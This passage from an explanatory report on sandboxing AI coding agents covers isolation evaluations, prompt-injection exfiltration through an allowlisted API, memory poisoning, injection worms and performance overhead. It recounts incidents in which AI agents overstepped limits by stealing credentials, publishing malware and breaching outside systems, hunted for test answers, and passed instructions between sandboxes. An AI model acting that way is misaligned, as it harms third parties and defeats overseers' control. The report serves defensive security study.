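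This is a cleaner test of the boundary than the IsolateGPT experiment, because the model's own resistance didn't affect the result. But the test is narrow, since every script needed an action that the task's permissions excluded. Meng and colleagues left out WASP's Reddit attacks, in which the agent is allowed to post comments and the harm comes from the comments' content. ceLLMate isn't designed to stop harm done through permitted actions.

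The evaluation tested how well models chose permissions for 209 shopping, travel and coding tasks, but not how many ordinary tasks an agent can finish inside the sandbox. Three models chose correctly more than 94% of the time in each category. Some errors left out a permission the task needed, which would probably have made the task fail. The sandbox made browsing GitLab take 7.25% to 15% longer, and longer lists of actions caused longer delays.

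### Using a fresh agent for each task

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, apply isolation to the data an agent can access. In their design, AgentSandbox, a permanent agent holds the user's personal data and never deals with outside services. For each task, it creates a temporary agent that gets only the data it needs and is deleted afterwards. Filters check the messages in both directions. A prompt injection can still mislead the temporary agent, but that agent has less data to leak, and the effect should end with the task.

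AgentSandbox was tested on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with GPT-4o and one kind of attack, a planted message telling the agent to do something else first. Averaged over the benchmark's four task groups, the attack succeeded 44.35% of the time without a defence and 4.34% with AgentSandbox. (The paper's text gives 58.84% instead of 44.35%, but that is the average share of tasks completed under attack.) Without an attack, the agent completed 82.00% of tasks with AgentSandbox and 83.81% without it, a difference of about three tasks.

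A much simpler defence achieved most of this reduction. It asked the model which tools the task would need and removed the rest before the agent started. Attack success fell to 8.90%, but the agent completed only 71.24% of harmless tasks. The AgentSandbox figures also cover the whole design, including its filters, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from isolation.

### Newer models and real sandboxes

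Current models are often harder to hijack. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a contest with 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, in which 0.5% to 8.5% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. It also cites a benchmark on which attacks against six leading models succeeded 13% to 43% of the time. The baseline success rate depends heavily on both the attack and the model, so it is risky to apply a percentage reduction from 2024 to an agent in use today.

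Two papers from late 2026 report large reductions in attack success on AgentDojo tasks, although neither retests the designs above. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* reports that turning enforcement on cut attack success from 47.3% to 2.5% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku together, but only from 76.8% to 47.3% for Grok-4. *Kairos*, which treats an agent's actions as transactions, reports a fall from 47.0% to 2.7% with the older GPT-4.1, and a slight increase in the number of harmless tasks completed.

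*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports the most relevant recent test for coding agents. The agent has legitimate reasons to upload files, such as a status report, but planted instructions tell it to include a secret. Singh and Srinivasa ran two sets of trials, with 110 and 300 runs. They judged each result by the files saved and the web requests received rather than by the defences' own logs, which might omit attacks the defences had missed.

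In Singh and Srinivasa's tests, a strict sandbox prevented all observable harm from the attacks, but it also cut the harmless tasks the agent completed to 6 of 8 in the first set and 12 of 24 in the second. When they let a program outside the sandbox send approved uploads, the agent could do its job again, but secrets also leaked through the approved service. They wrote the tasks to study this conflict, so a strict sandbox would probably block fewer of the tasks given to a coding agent that rarely needs the network.

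A sandbox also has to cover the route the attack takes. In *Names Are Not Objects* (2026), every attack succeeded against an undefended coding agent, and sandboxing the agent's commands stopped only a minority of them. Some of the remaining attacks planted a file that did its damage when the developer later ran it outside the sandbox. Others didn't use a sandboxed command.

### Preventing an action and limiting its consequences

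Most of the tests above report an attack success rate, which is how often the attacker got what they wanted. This is a reasonable measure for a defence that blocks actions, but it can be badly misleading for one that limits the consequences of those actions.

Suppose an agent tries to delete a company's database in 10 out of 1,000 tasks. One company uses a filter that blocks nine of the attempts, but the tenth destroys the live database, which costs the company $1,000,000. Another company blocks none of them, but its agent works on a copy that costs $2,000 to replace each time. The second company loses $20,000, one-fiftieth as much as the first, even though its defence is ten times worse when measured by successful deletions.

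To measure consequences, researchers have to let the harmful action happen, or assume that it will, and then check what changed outside the boundary and how hard the damage was to repair. A simple count would score the deletion at Replit as a complete failure, even though Lemkin got the data back and the lasting damage was much smaller than it first appeared.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which the two measures differ. The researchers ran 94 dangerous commands through a real sandbox. Twenty-eight results were inconclusive, for example because the agent refused or the command had no effect. Of the other 66 commands, the sandbox and its approval step refused 61 and failed to prevent five. Only one of those five crossed the boundary, so containment failed once. The experiment also showed that the sandbox could let a command delete a file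 it was not allowed to write to, which the researchers' model of the sandbox had assumed was impossible.

### Perfect scores on fixed lists

Some sandboxes have stopped every dangerous command in a test. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers, one of which describes a transactional sandbox, which can undo an agent's actions. It intercepted 100% of high-risk commands in its developers' own evaluation. The strength of such a result depends partly on the number of tests. If a sandbox fails against a proportion *f* of attacks, its chance of stopping 12 randomly chosen attacks in a row is

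(1 − *f*)¹².

ceLLMate stopped all 12 attacks, but a sandbox that fails against 22% of attacks would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same. The result is therefore weak evidence against a failure rate as high as one in five. If ceLLMate had stopped all of 300 attacks, the same 5% chance would correspond to a failure rate of about 1%.

Even that would be too optimistic, because attackers look for what the designers missed rather than choosing at random. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, a tool that uses a language model to invent ways around denylists (lists of forbidden commands) and runs each attempt to see whether it works. Its developers collected 1,709 denylists from GitHub and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% were vulnerable, depending on the type of bypass. Many of those lists would presumably get a perfect score on a test that included only the commands they name.

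Filters that look for prompt injections can also fail against new or adapted attacks. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter protecting the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro stopped every attack from a fixed set, but 8.2% of attacks succeeded once a program generated new ones. *Agentic AI Security* cites earlier research in which attackers who adapted to each of eight defences got past them about half the time.

A sandbox that blocks everything by default should be more reliable, because it doesn't have to recognise an attack from the wording of a command. But a tester can easily overlook a route to a blocked file. *SaltBench* (2026) describes a check that seemed to confirm that an agent couldn't read stored credentials. The check tried to read them through the shell and through a program started from code, both of which ran inside the sandbox. The harness's own file-reading tool ran outside it and could still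 open the files. The researchers had no sign that an agent had used the gap, but they caution that this doesn't mean the files were protected.

### Which harms the studies cover

Most of these experiments involve an attacker, and theft is the harm they cover best. There is much less evidence about honest mistakes and overeager actions, even though the deletion at Replit involved no attacker. None of the access control papers among the 39 in Rashidi's review deals with overeager actions. Rashidi also found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark, so ranking the designs by their published percentages would be unwise.

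The results above also don't cover resource exhaustion, such as when a runaway program fills the disk or uses all the memory. Containers can limit memory and processor time, but these studies don't measure how much those limits help with agents. In the table, "no result" means the findings discussed here don't cover that harm separately.

| Study | Loss of local files | Theft of secrets | Contamination between apps or users | Exhaustion of resources |
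| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Wu and colleagues (IsolateGPT) | No result | Reduced, but depends on users heeding warnings | Reduced between apps, sometimes without relying on the user | No result |
| Meng and colleagues (ceLLMate) | No result, though it blocked deletion of online projects | Blocked in scripted attacks | No result | No result |
| Zhang and colleagues (AgentSandbox) | No result | Probably reduced, as part of the overall attack rate | No result | No result |
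| Singh and Srinivasa (strict sandbox) | No result | No theft observed | No result | No result |
| *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* | Probably reduced, but blocking writes didn't guarantee blocking deletions | No result | No result | No result |

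## What harm gets past a sandbox?

Even inside its sandbox, an agent can do harm by misusing the files, websites and accounts it needs for its work. A coding agent with no network access, writable files or logins would be very safe, but it could do almost nothing. Every useful sandbox therefore allows some access that an attacker or a mistaken agent can misuse.

### Leaks through an approved domain

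Claude Cowork's egress allowlist has to include Anthropic's API, the service that programs use to send requests to Claude, because the product needs it to work. An outside party reported to Anthropic that this one entry was enough to leak a user's files. Claude followed hidden instructions in a malicious file in the user's folder and uploaded other files from the folder to an Anthropic account that the attacker controlled. The egress proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the list, and in Anthropic's view the sandbox had worked perfectly.

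A single domain usually offers many functions to many customers. Anthropic's API runs Claude and also stores files for anyone with an account, so allowing the domain to give an agent access to the model also allowed uploads to strangers' accounts. Similarly, if a company allowlists a code-hosting site so that its agent can download libraries, the agent could also publish there if an attacker supplied a login.

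Anthropic's fix checks whose credentials a request carries as well as where it is going. A proxy inside the virtual machine intercepts traffic to the API and passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine, so a request with anyone else's key fails. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic can't distinguish Cowork requests from those of other customers' programs at its servers. But an agent with full control of the virtual machine could presumably tamper with the proxy.

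The fix also covers only one domain, and it was fairly easy because Anthropic runs both the sandbox and the service. To prevent leaks through someone else's file-sharing site, a company would need suitable tokens from that site or a proxy that decrypts and inspects every request. Singh and Srinivasa had the same problem when secrets leaked through their approved upload service.

### Damage inside the workspace

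An agent that has permission to edit files can also damage them. Anthropic accepts that a hijacked Claude could damage anything in the folder a Cowork user has chosen. The design aims only to confine the damage to that folder, and even this holds only until the user connects other services. The possible harm therefore depends largely on whether the user shares a folder containing, for example, a single report or ten years of accounts.

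Cowork's setting that forbids deletion presumably still lets the agent overwrite a file with the wrong contents, which is harder to notice than a deleted file. A changed formula in a spreadsheet might go unnoticed for months, and by then the backups could contain the same error.

Code written inside a sandbox can also do damage later, if an agent adds a harmful line and the developer accepts the change and runs the program outside the sandbox with full permissions. Some of the attacks in *Names Are Not Objects* worked this way. A sandbox limits what commands can do while they run, but somebody still has to check the files they create or change.

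### Authorised actions on outside systems

Many agents use connectors, add-ons that let them work with email, calendars, databases and other services. When an agent sends an email, the sandbox just lets the request out to the mail server, which sends the message from its own machine using the user's authority. No boundary on the user's computer can contain the result, and restoring the sandbox to an earlier state doesn't recall the email.

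If a malicious document gets an agent to send data through a connector, the log shows only a successful, authorised call, according to Anthropic. Anthropic therefore tries to inspect tool output before the model reads it, although this adds delay and misses some attacks. Vetting the connector isn't enough either, because a sound GitHub connector can still deliver a document with planted instructions, and a remote connector's operator can change its behaviour after the user has approved it.

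CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, distinguishes between whether an agent can reach a resource and what it may do there. A sandbox controls only the first. In CoSAI's example, an agent's permissions specified which part of a service it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI recommends that each permission specify the person the agent is acting for, the action, the resource and the conditions, and that permissions become narrower each time one agent delegates to another. Docker's *17,600 Actions* also recommends requiring explicit authorisation for external or destructive actions and issuing credentials that work only for the current operation. Docker sells a sandbox for agents, so it has little reason to exaggerate the limits of sandboxes.

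An agent can misuse the access it is given without escaping its sandbox. In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, researchers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access with its cybersecurity safeguards off, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the institute said it found no resulting harm and that the model hadn't escaped its sandbox.

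### Instructions that survive the session

Deleting a sandbox after each task should remove anything an attacker planted in it, but not malicious instructions in material the agent keeps between sessions. Agents keep a growing amount of this material, including memories of the user, project instruction files and the saved state of scheduled jobs, and they load it again at every start, even in a new sandbox. For example, an agent might read a malicious web page on Monday, save a false "preference" to its memory and act on it on Friday, even though it has read nothing suspicious that day. AgentSandbox's temporary agents avoid this only if nothing they write is kept after they finish.

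Instructions can also arrive with a project. NVIDIA's list of possible carriers includes downloaded code, its version history and the instruction files written for agents. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let a project's files take effect in Claude Code before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Claude Code now waits for the user's agreement, but a user can still trust the wrong project.

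Ordinary conversation can also carry a malicious prompt to an agent. After the internal exercise in which Claude leaked cloud credentials, Anthropic's staff shared the malicious prompt on Slack to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, and the staff added a distinctive string of text to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

Anthropic expects agents to need classifiers that check stored material at the start of each session. Docker suggests controlling which persistent stores an agent can write to, and granting read and write permissions separately. Blocking an agent from writing to its own memory prevents it from poisoning that memory, but also from remembering the user's preferences.

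### Three incidents at Anthropic

The boundary works as intended in all of these cases, but in the summer of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed cases in which a boundary was missing or failed.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, found in a review of 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed and then gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open, so the models reached the internet without breaking out of the environment. The prompt had told them that they had no internet access.

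In the most serious incident, a model took login credentials from one organisation and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published malicious software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get further into the company's systems. The third incident compromised one company's web application. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

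The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. In terms of expected harm, *p* was tiny but *D* was not, and the damage fell on those who had no part in the tests. AI companies run so many of these tests that even a rare failure will probably happen sooner or later.

The oldest model, Claude Opus 4.7, continued despite signs that its target was real, while the newest stopped once it concluded that it was attacking a real system. Anthropic warns against concluding much from these three incidents because they weren't a controlled comparison.

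In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company placed more blame on the models, writing that they may have explained away evidence that the systems were real and that they were willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It also admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

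Anthropic has since added a classifier that monitors for attempts to leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also moved its riskiest internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation. It has asked outside testers to check before every test that the environment is sealed, and to check that each task can be solved, because agents often look for workarounds when a task is impossible. Prompts should now include an instruction not to use the internet instead of a claim that the model can't. If the claim is false, the model may treat the real systems it finds as part of the exercise.

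Anthropic also searched recent tests in its own sandboxes and found no case of a model breaking out. It found several configuration mistakes that models had used, but none led to a compromise outside the sandboxes.

### Two training pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents got past a working boundary. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. They also gained full administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected. Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) calls the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited, and warns that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have had much worse consequences.

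OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. One of its teams saw unauthorised internet access in late May, more than six weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the people leading the security response didn't know how significant the other team's observation was. OpenAI also had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

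OpenAI first treated the incident mainly as a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* now attributes it to models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. This complicates Woodward's view that the model simply did what it was asked. The search for test answers was the main cause, but some agents stopped working on their own tests and began collecting access and credentials for the group. A few others refused to take part.

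After the July incident, OpenAI paused some training and began separating its sandboxes more strictly. It also arranged its networks so that one compromised component shouldn't be enough to reach the internet. It made monitoring compulsory whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

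Despite these measures, an agent in a training run reached the public internet again on 20 September. OpenAI's argument that the training was safe had assumed that the model couldn't do this and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

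OpenAI then paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company had also warned federal agencies about agents that went beyond their instructions on government websites during the summer. Those incidents didn't appear to expose any nonpublic information.

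OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before that, it had teams of agents try to break out of the new environments and fixed the flaws they found. By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents.

In the tests that led to the summer's incidents, both companies had deliberately switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often a coding agent on a laptop would behave this way, but better evidence of what a capable model can do if it tries. *Measuring and mitigating agent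 sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that recent Claude models reached outside deliberately weakened sandboxes in a fifth to a third of tempting test scenarios, and that simple mitigations reduced this by up to 96%.

### Is a sandbox enough for very capable agents?

In September, Matthew Green, a cryptography professor at Johns Hopkins University, took up this dispute in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026). He says he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments, but he also raises a serious problem of his own. At OpenAI, agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another in a shared service, and these changed what the recipients did. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green calls these "the two halves of a worm" (a program that copies itself from one machine to the next). One half is a message that hijacks an agent,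 and the other is an agent that passes the message on. Replacing the shared service with email or Slack, and the test agents with people's personal assistants, would leave all the ingredients of a worm in place.

The worm would still spread by email if every assistant ran in a flawless sandbox, because the assistants' job is to read and send email. Green cites evidence from OpenAI that models will pass on prompt injections that copy themselves, though he notes that nobody has seen one in the wild.

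Whether such a worm would spread depends on a simple product. If *n* other agents read the messages from each hijacked agent, and each has a chance *q* of obeying and passing the instructions on, then one hijacked agent produces on average

*R* = *n* × *q*

more. The worm grows if *R* is above 1 and dies out if it is below. Suppose *q* is 0.1%, about the rate at which single prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. Each agent would then need more than 1,000 readers. If an attacker refined the message until *q* reached 5%, 20 readers would be the threshold, and many company Slack channels have more members than that. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured *q* for a real worm. They do suggest that training models to resist prompt injection, and limiting how many recipients an agent can contact unasked, would help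 more than a better virtual machine.

Other sceptics doubt that the sandbox itself can contain an agent. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) writes "It won't work" and quotes a post about GPT 5.6-Cyber from the security firm Trail of Bits. The firm concludes that an ordinary virtual machine can't contain an agent with strong hacking skills because "There is simply too much attack surface." Even harmless features, such as a display, give the agent more to exploit.

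The usual reply is to build from well-tested components and not to depend on any one of them. Years of use do make a component safer than new code, but capable agents can still find flaws that people have missed. Anthropic reported that its hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp had all been dependable, while the part that failed in the Cowork leak was a proxy its own engineers had written. But it published that account in May, before the summer's incidents. OpenAI's October results, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, include escapes from hardened virtual machines and a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, all found by its testing agents.

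That strengthens the case for several layers. Suppose a sandbox fails in one run in 1,000 and a monitor misses one escape in ten. If the failures are independent, an escape goes unnoticed in one run in 10,000. They may well not be independent, because an agent skilled enough to escape may also be good at hiding it. The monitor can also have flaws. Reuters reported that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found one that could have let OpenAI's agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations said they had not verified the fixes. An alert also achieves little if the run continues, as it did in September.

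The sceptics are right that a sandbox alone isn't enough for very capable agents, but it is still necessary, because an agent with no sandbox doesn't need to find a flaw to do harm. But adding more of the same isolation is often the wrong response. For example, checking the session token stopped the leak from Cowork through the approved domain, which a second virtual machine would not have done. An agent that can send payments needs a spending limit at the bank, because no setting on the user's computer can reverse a completed payment.

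## What does isolation cost in time, memory and money?

For one person running one coding agent, isolation usually adds a few percent to the time a task takes, because the agent spends much of that time waiting for the model. The overhead rises when commands do heavy work, when every command gets a new sandbox, or when a company runs thousands of agents at once. Starting an environment, handling system calls and passing traffic through a proxy all take time. Isolation also uses memory, and engineers have to maintain it.

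### Starting the environment

To start a container, the kernel sets up namespaces and control groups, assembles the file tree and launches the first process. gVisor also has to start the Sentry and the Gofer, and a microVM has to boot its own kernel.

Creating a container takes little time, and gVisor adds about a tenth of a second. *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) timed runc, the standard program for launching containers, on a virtual machine with one processor. runc took 44 milliseconds when run alone and 61 beside a program that kept the processor busy. When a container is launched through Docker, most of the rest of the delay comes from Docker itself. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) reports an early independent test of gVisor, on a server with two 8-core Intel processors and 128 GB of memory. Creating and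 destroying a container through Docker took 1.01 seconds with runc and 1.12 seconds with gVisor.

The usual figure for starting a microVM is 125 milliseconds, which comes from the engineers who built Firecracker (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, *Firecracker*, 2020). They used a server with 48 Intel cores and 384 GB of memory, and timed the start until the guest kernel launched its first process. They had stripped that kernel of almost all its drivers; Ubuntu's standard kernel took 900 milliseconds longer. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) reports 2.4 seconds for Firecracker, 0.57 for Docker and 0.68 for gVisor. That paper presents a competing system, which may have biased its tests, but the gap between the two Firecracker figures probably comes mostly from what each test counted as a start.

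Loading the software an agent needs can take far longer than starting the sandbox. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that starting a container whose image was not yet on the machine and importing three common Python packages took 17.4 seconds over a 1 Gbit/s link. Downloading and unpacking the layer with the packages took 15.0 seconds. Starting the container and importing the packages took only 2.1 seconds, so a faster isolation mechanism would have made little difference.

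Preparing a container's files can be slow even after they have been downloaded. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on software engineering tasks 144 times, in containers on a 24-core Intel machine with 128 GB of memory. Start-up took 31–48% of the total time, not counting downloads. The main cause was that Podman, the container tool, remapped the ownership of the files in each image, which averaged 3.5 GB. Remapping once per image instead of once per task would presumably avoid most of the delay.

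Another remedy is to fetch files only when a program opens them. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. Programs read only 4.2% to 13.3% of the data in a sample of the platform's images. A job that launched 8,192 containers across ten servers took about 35 minutes with on-demand fetching and more than an hour with full downloads.

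### Slower system calls and file access

A sandboxed program that is only calculating runs at nearly full speed under all of these mechanisms. gVisor's *Performance Guide* explains that the program's instructions run directly on the processor, so the delay comes from system calls, which are the program's requests to the kernel.

The delay from checking a system call depends on where the check runs. *SysComb* (2026) timed one of the simplest system calls under several interception methods. A call took 0.2 to 0.5 microseconds when the check stayed within the program or the kernel, as it does with an ordinary seccomp filter. It took 2.7 to 12 microseconds when the processor had to switch to a separate monitoring process and back.

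gVisor shows the same pattern. Young and colleagues built three versions of one system call into it. The call took 0.63 microseconds when the Sentry could answer alone, against 0.29 in a container. It took about 6 microseconds when the Sentry had to ask the host's kernel, and 45.5 when it needed the Gofer. Opening and closing a file outside the sandbox was slowest of all, at 518 microseconds against 2.4 in a container, or 216 times as long. Importing Python packages, which opens many files, usually took two to four times as long.

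These figures are old, and the software has since changed. *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) still found gVisor's file access "severely hampered" by the separate Gofer. gVisor's developers distinguish overhead from its design, such as the detour through the Sentry, from overhead due to its implementation, such as network code that is less efficient than Linux's. Only the implementation overhead can shrink much. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for healthcare agents, reports that gVisor slows sequential file reads by 20–40%. This is a mild case because reading one long file requires few requests to the Gofer.

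A microVM's guest kernel handles most system calls itself, and the delay comes when data crosses a virtual device. In the 2020 tests, Firecracker managed about 13,000 small disk reads a second on hardware capable of more than 340,000, because it handled them one at a time. Its network carried about 15 gigabits a second, compared with 44 on the host. Agache and colleagues expected to improve both, and hadn't found network speed to be a problem in production.

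Operating system rules add the least overhead, since permitted calls go straight to the host's kernel. *Sandlock* reports its developers' own test with Redis, a database that does little except answer small network requests, on a six-core AMD machine with 8 GB of memory. Redis ran at close to its normal speed under Sandlock and at about 76% of it under Docker. Few agents' commands are as demanding, so the test probably overstates how much Docker slows a typical coding session.

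### Traffic through a proxy

An egress proxy adds a roughly fixed delay to each new connection because it checks the connection before any data flows. If the proxy also decrypts the traffic to inspect it, the delay grows with the amount of data.

The fixed delay from isolation is tiny compared with the time a model call takes. *Caging the Agents* estimates that gVisor's own network code adds 2 to 5 milliseconds per new connection, while the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. *Airlock* (2026) tests a heavier design, which splits an agent system's components across two virtual machines with encrypted memory. Model calls still accounted for more than 70% of users' waiting time. Adding a tamper-resistant record of the agent's actions raised the average wait by 4%, from 91.4 to 95.0 seconds. The overhead was higher for tasks that used the network heavily, possibly because the channel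 between the machines transfers bulk data slowly.

### What the delays add to a whole session

Suppose a session has 50 tool calls, each needing 8 seconds of model time and 2 seconds of execution. Without isolation it takes 500 seconds, 400 of which go on the model. Isolation adds

added time = *k* × *s* + *r* × *E*,

where *k* is the number of sandboxes started, *s* is the time each takes to start, *r* is the fraction by which isolation slows execution, and *E* is the total execution time. One sandbox that starts in 1 second and slows execution by 10% adds 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 11 seconds, or 2.2%. A fresh sandbox for every call adds 50 + 10 = 60 seconds, or 12%.

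Isolation slows only the 100 seconds of execution. Even if it doubled that time, a session with one sandbox would take about 20% longer.

These proportions appear realistic. In the runs that Zheng and colleagues measured, the model took 40–45% of the total time and tools took 13–24%. If a stricter sandbox made those tools 10% slower, the whole task would take 1.3% to 2.4% longer. Isolation can add more time when it needs extra model calls, which is why IsolateGPT added up to 30% to most queries and far more to some.

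The same formula gives very different results for other kinds of work. All the numbers in this table are illustrative and based on 50 calls per session and 1 second to start a sandbox.

| Session | Without isolation | Added time | Overhead |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 8 s of model time and 2 s of execution per call; one sandbox; 10% slowdown | 500 s | 11 s | 2.2% |
| The same, with a fresh sandbox for every call | 500 s | 60 s | 12% |
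| Long builds: 8 s of model time and 60 s of execution per call; one sandbox; 50% slowdown | 3,400 s | 1,501 s | 44% |
| Fast model, short commands: 1 s of model time and 0.04 s of execution per call; a fresh sandbox for every call; 10% slowdown | 52 s | 50 s | 97% |

### When the slowdown matters

Compiling a large program opens thousands of small files and starts many short processes, the operations gVisor handles worst. At the 2019 speed, opening and closing 100,000 files stored outside the sandbox during a build would take 52 seconds, compared with a quarter of a second in a container. Keeping the files in the Sentry's own in-memory file system avoids most of this delay. Young and colleagues found that doing so cut Python import times by 40% to 70%.

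Large test suites are the most common heavy job. In Zheng and colleagues' study, running tests took 73% of the time agents spent on shell commands when the model was Claude Haiku 4.5, and 45% when it was GLM-4.7-Flash. Tools took from 0% to 86% of the time after start-up, depending on the task, so an average is a poor guide to a particular project. A developer could measure how much the sandbox slows a project by running its test suite once inside the sandbox and once outside.

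Starting a sandbox for each command often takes far longer than running the command. *AgentLens* (2026) recorded median run times of 2.9 milliseconds for grep, a text search tool, and 40.7 milliseconds for Python. A sandbox that takes 1 second to start takes over 300 times as long as the median grep command. Users may barely notice the delay with today's slower models, but it becomes a larger share of the total time as models get faster.

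When thousands of agents run in parallel, slow starts and idle memory require extra servers, and the agents begin to slow one another down. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran a memory benchmark while up to seven other programs on the same machine competed for memory. Performance fell in both containers and gVisor, which rely on the host's kernel to allocate memory. Firecracker's performance held steady because its guest kernel mostly reuses memory it already has after start-up.

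### Warm pools and reuse

The usual way to hide start-up time is a warm pool, a set of sandboxes started in advance and kept waiting. AWS does this for Lambda, its service for running customers' short programs, because even 125 milliseconds is too long when a user is waiting. The average size of the pool follows from a simple rule:

pool size = sandboxes needed per second × seconds to start one.

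If a system starts 8 new sandboxes a second and each takes 125 milliseconds to start, one spare microVM is enough. If each start took 17.4 seconds, as it did when the image had not been downloaded, the pool would need about 139 spares.

Warm pools are now a standard feature. The sample code for Kubernetes' Agent Sandbox, for example, requests a sandbox from a named pool. The operator still has to guess which software to load in advance. Sivaraman and colleagues studied 6,833 agent sessions and found that in 30.8% of them the agent imported new packages after its first round of code. Loading every package in advance would slow startup. Their system starts each sandbox from a saved copy of memory with the packages already imported, which takes about 0.32 seconds plus 3.1 milliseconds per megabyte, or about 0.4 seconds for a 32 MB copy and more than 3 seconds for a 1 GB copy. They therefore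 keep several small copies and choose the one that best fits each request.

An unused sandbox is as clean as a new one. Giving a used sandbox to someone else saves even more time but is dangerous, because the previous user's files and anything an attacker planted may still be there. Podala Narasimha warns that a sandbox kept across users becomes "a channel for cross-session contamination" and recommends a new one for each session.

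Some of DeepSeek's agents tried to overwrite the shell program in their own sandboxes, in some cases so that it would insert commands into later shell sessions. If an agent did this in a sandbox that was then reused, the next user would run the altered shell. DeepSeek does reuse containers for short, self-contained jobs, with only "best-effort" clean-up after each one. That may be acceptable when every job belongs to one company, but it would be a poor design for a service with many customers.

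AWS Lambda reuses a microVM only for the same customer's function and replaces it after at most 12 hours. For a coding agent, the natural equivalent is one sandbox per task. A fresh sandbox for every tool call would be cleaner, but it would lose the packages the agent had installed and the programs it had started, unless the harness saved and restored them each time.

### Memory held by each sandbox

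The isolation software itself needs little memory. Young and colleagues cite a design target of 15 MB for gVisor. The Firecracker process uses about 3 MB per microVM on the host, compared with 131 MB for QEMU, a conventional virtual machine program. But the 3 MB does not include the guest kernel or anything running on it.

Huang and colleagues describe two ways in which microVMs waste memory. When a program in the guest reads a file, the guest and the host may each keep a copy in case the program needs it again. And when the program frees memory, the guest doesn't return it to the host unless engineers configure it to. DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers on one server, or 800 microVMs. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the containers and microVMs do different kinds of work and the containers run inside larger virtual machines.

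In a test, DeepSeek cut peak memory use by 40.2% by letting microVMs share the host's copy of each file. But Agache and colleagues advise public cloud services against sharing files between customers' microVMs, because an attacker can learn what another customer is doing by timing access to shared data. For similar reasons, AWS turns off a processor feature that lets each core run two programs at once, which reduces capacity somewhat. Such leaks are less of a risk for DeepSeek because it uses all its sandboxes for its own training and testing.

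An agent's own programs usually need far more memory than the isolation does. In Zheng and colleagues' runs, memory use stayed around 185 MB while the agent was thinking and jumped during tests, typically for a second or two, reaching 2 to 4 GB in the most demanding tasks. An operator who reserves 4 GB for every agent can fit 32 on a 128 GB server, and most of that memory will be unused most of the time.

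### The price of idle sandboxes

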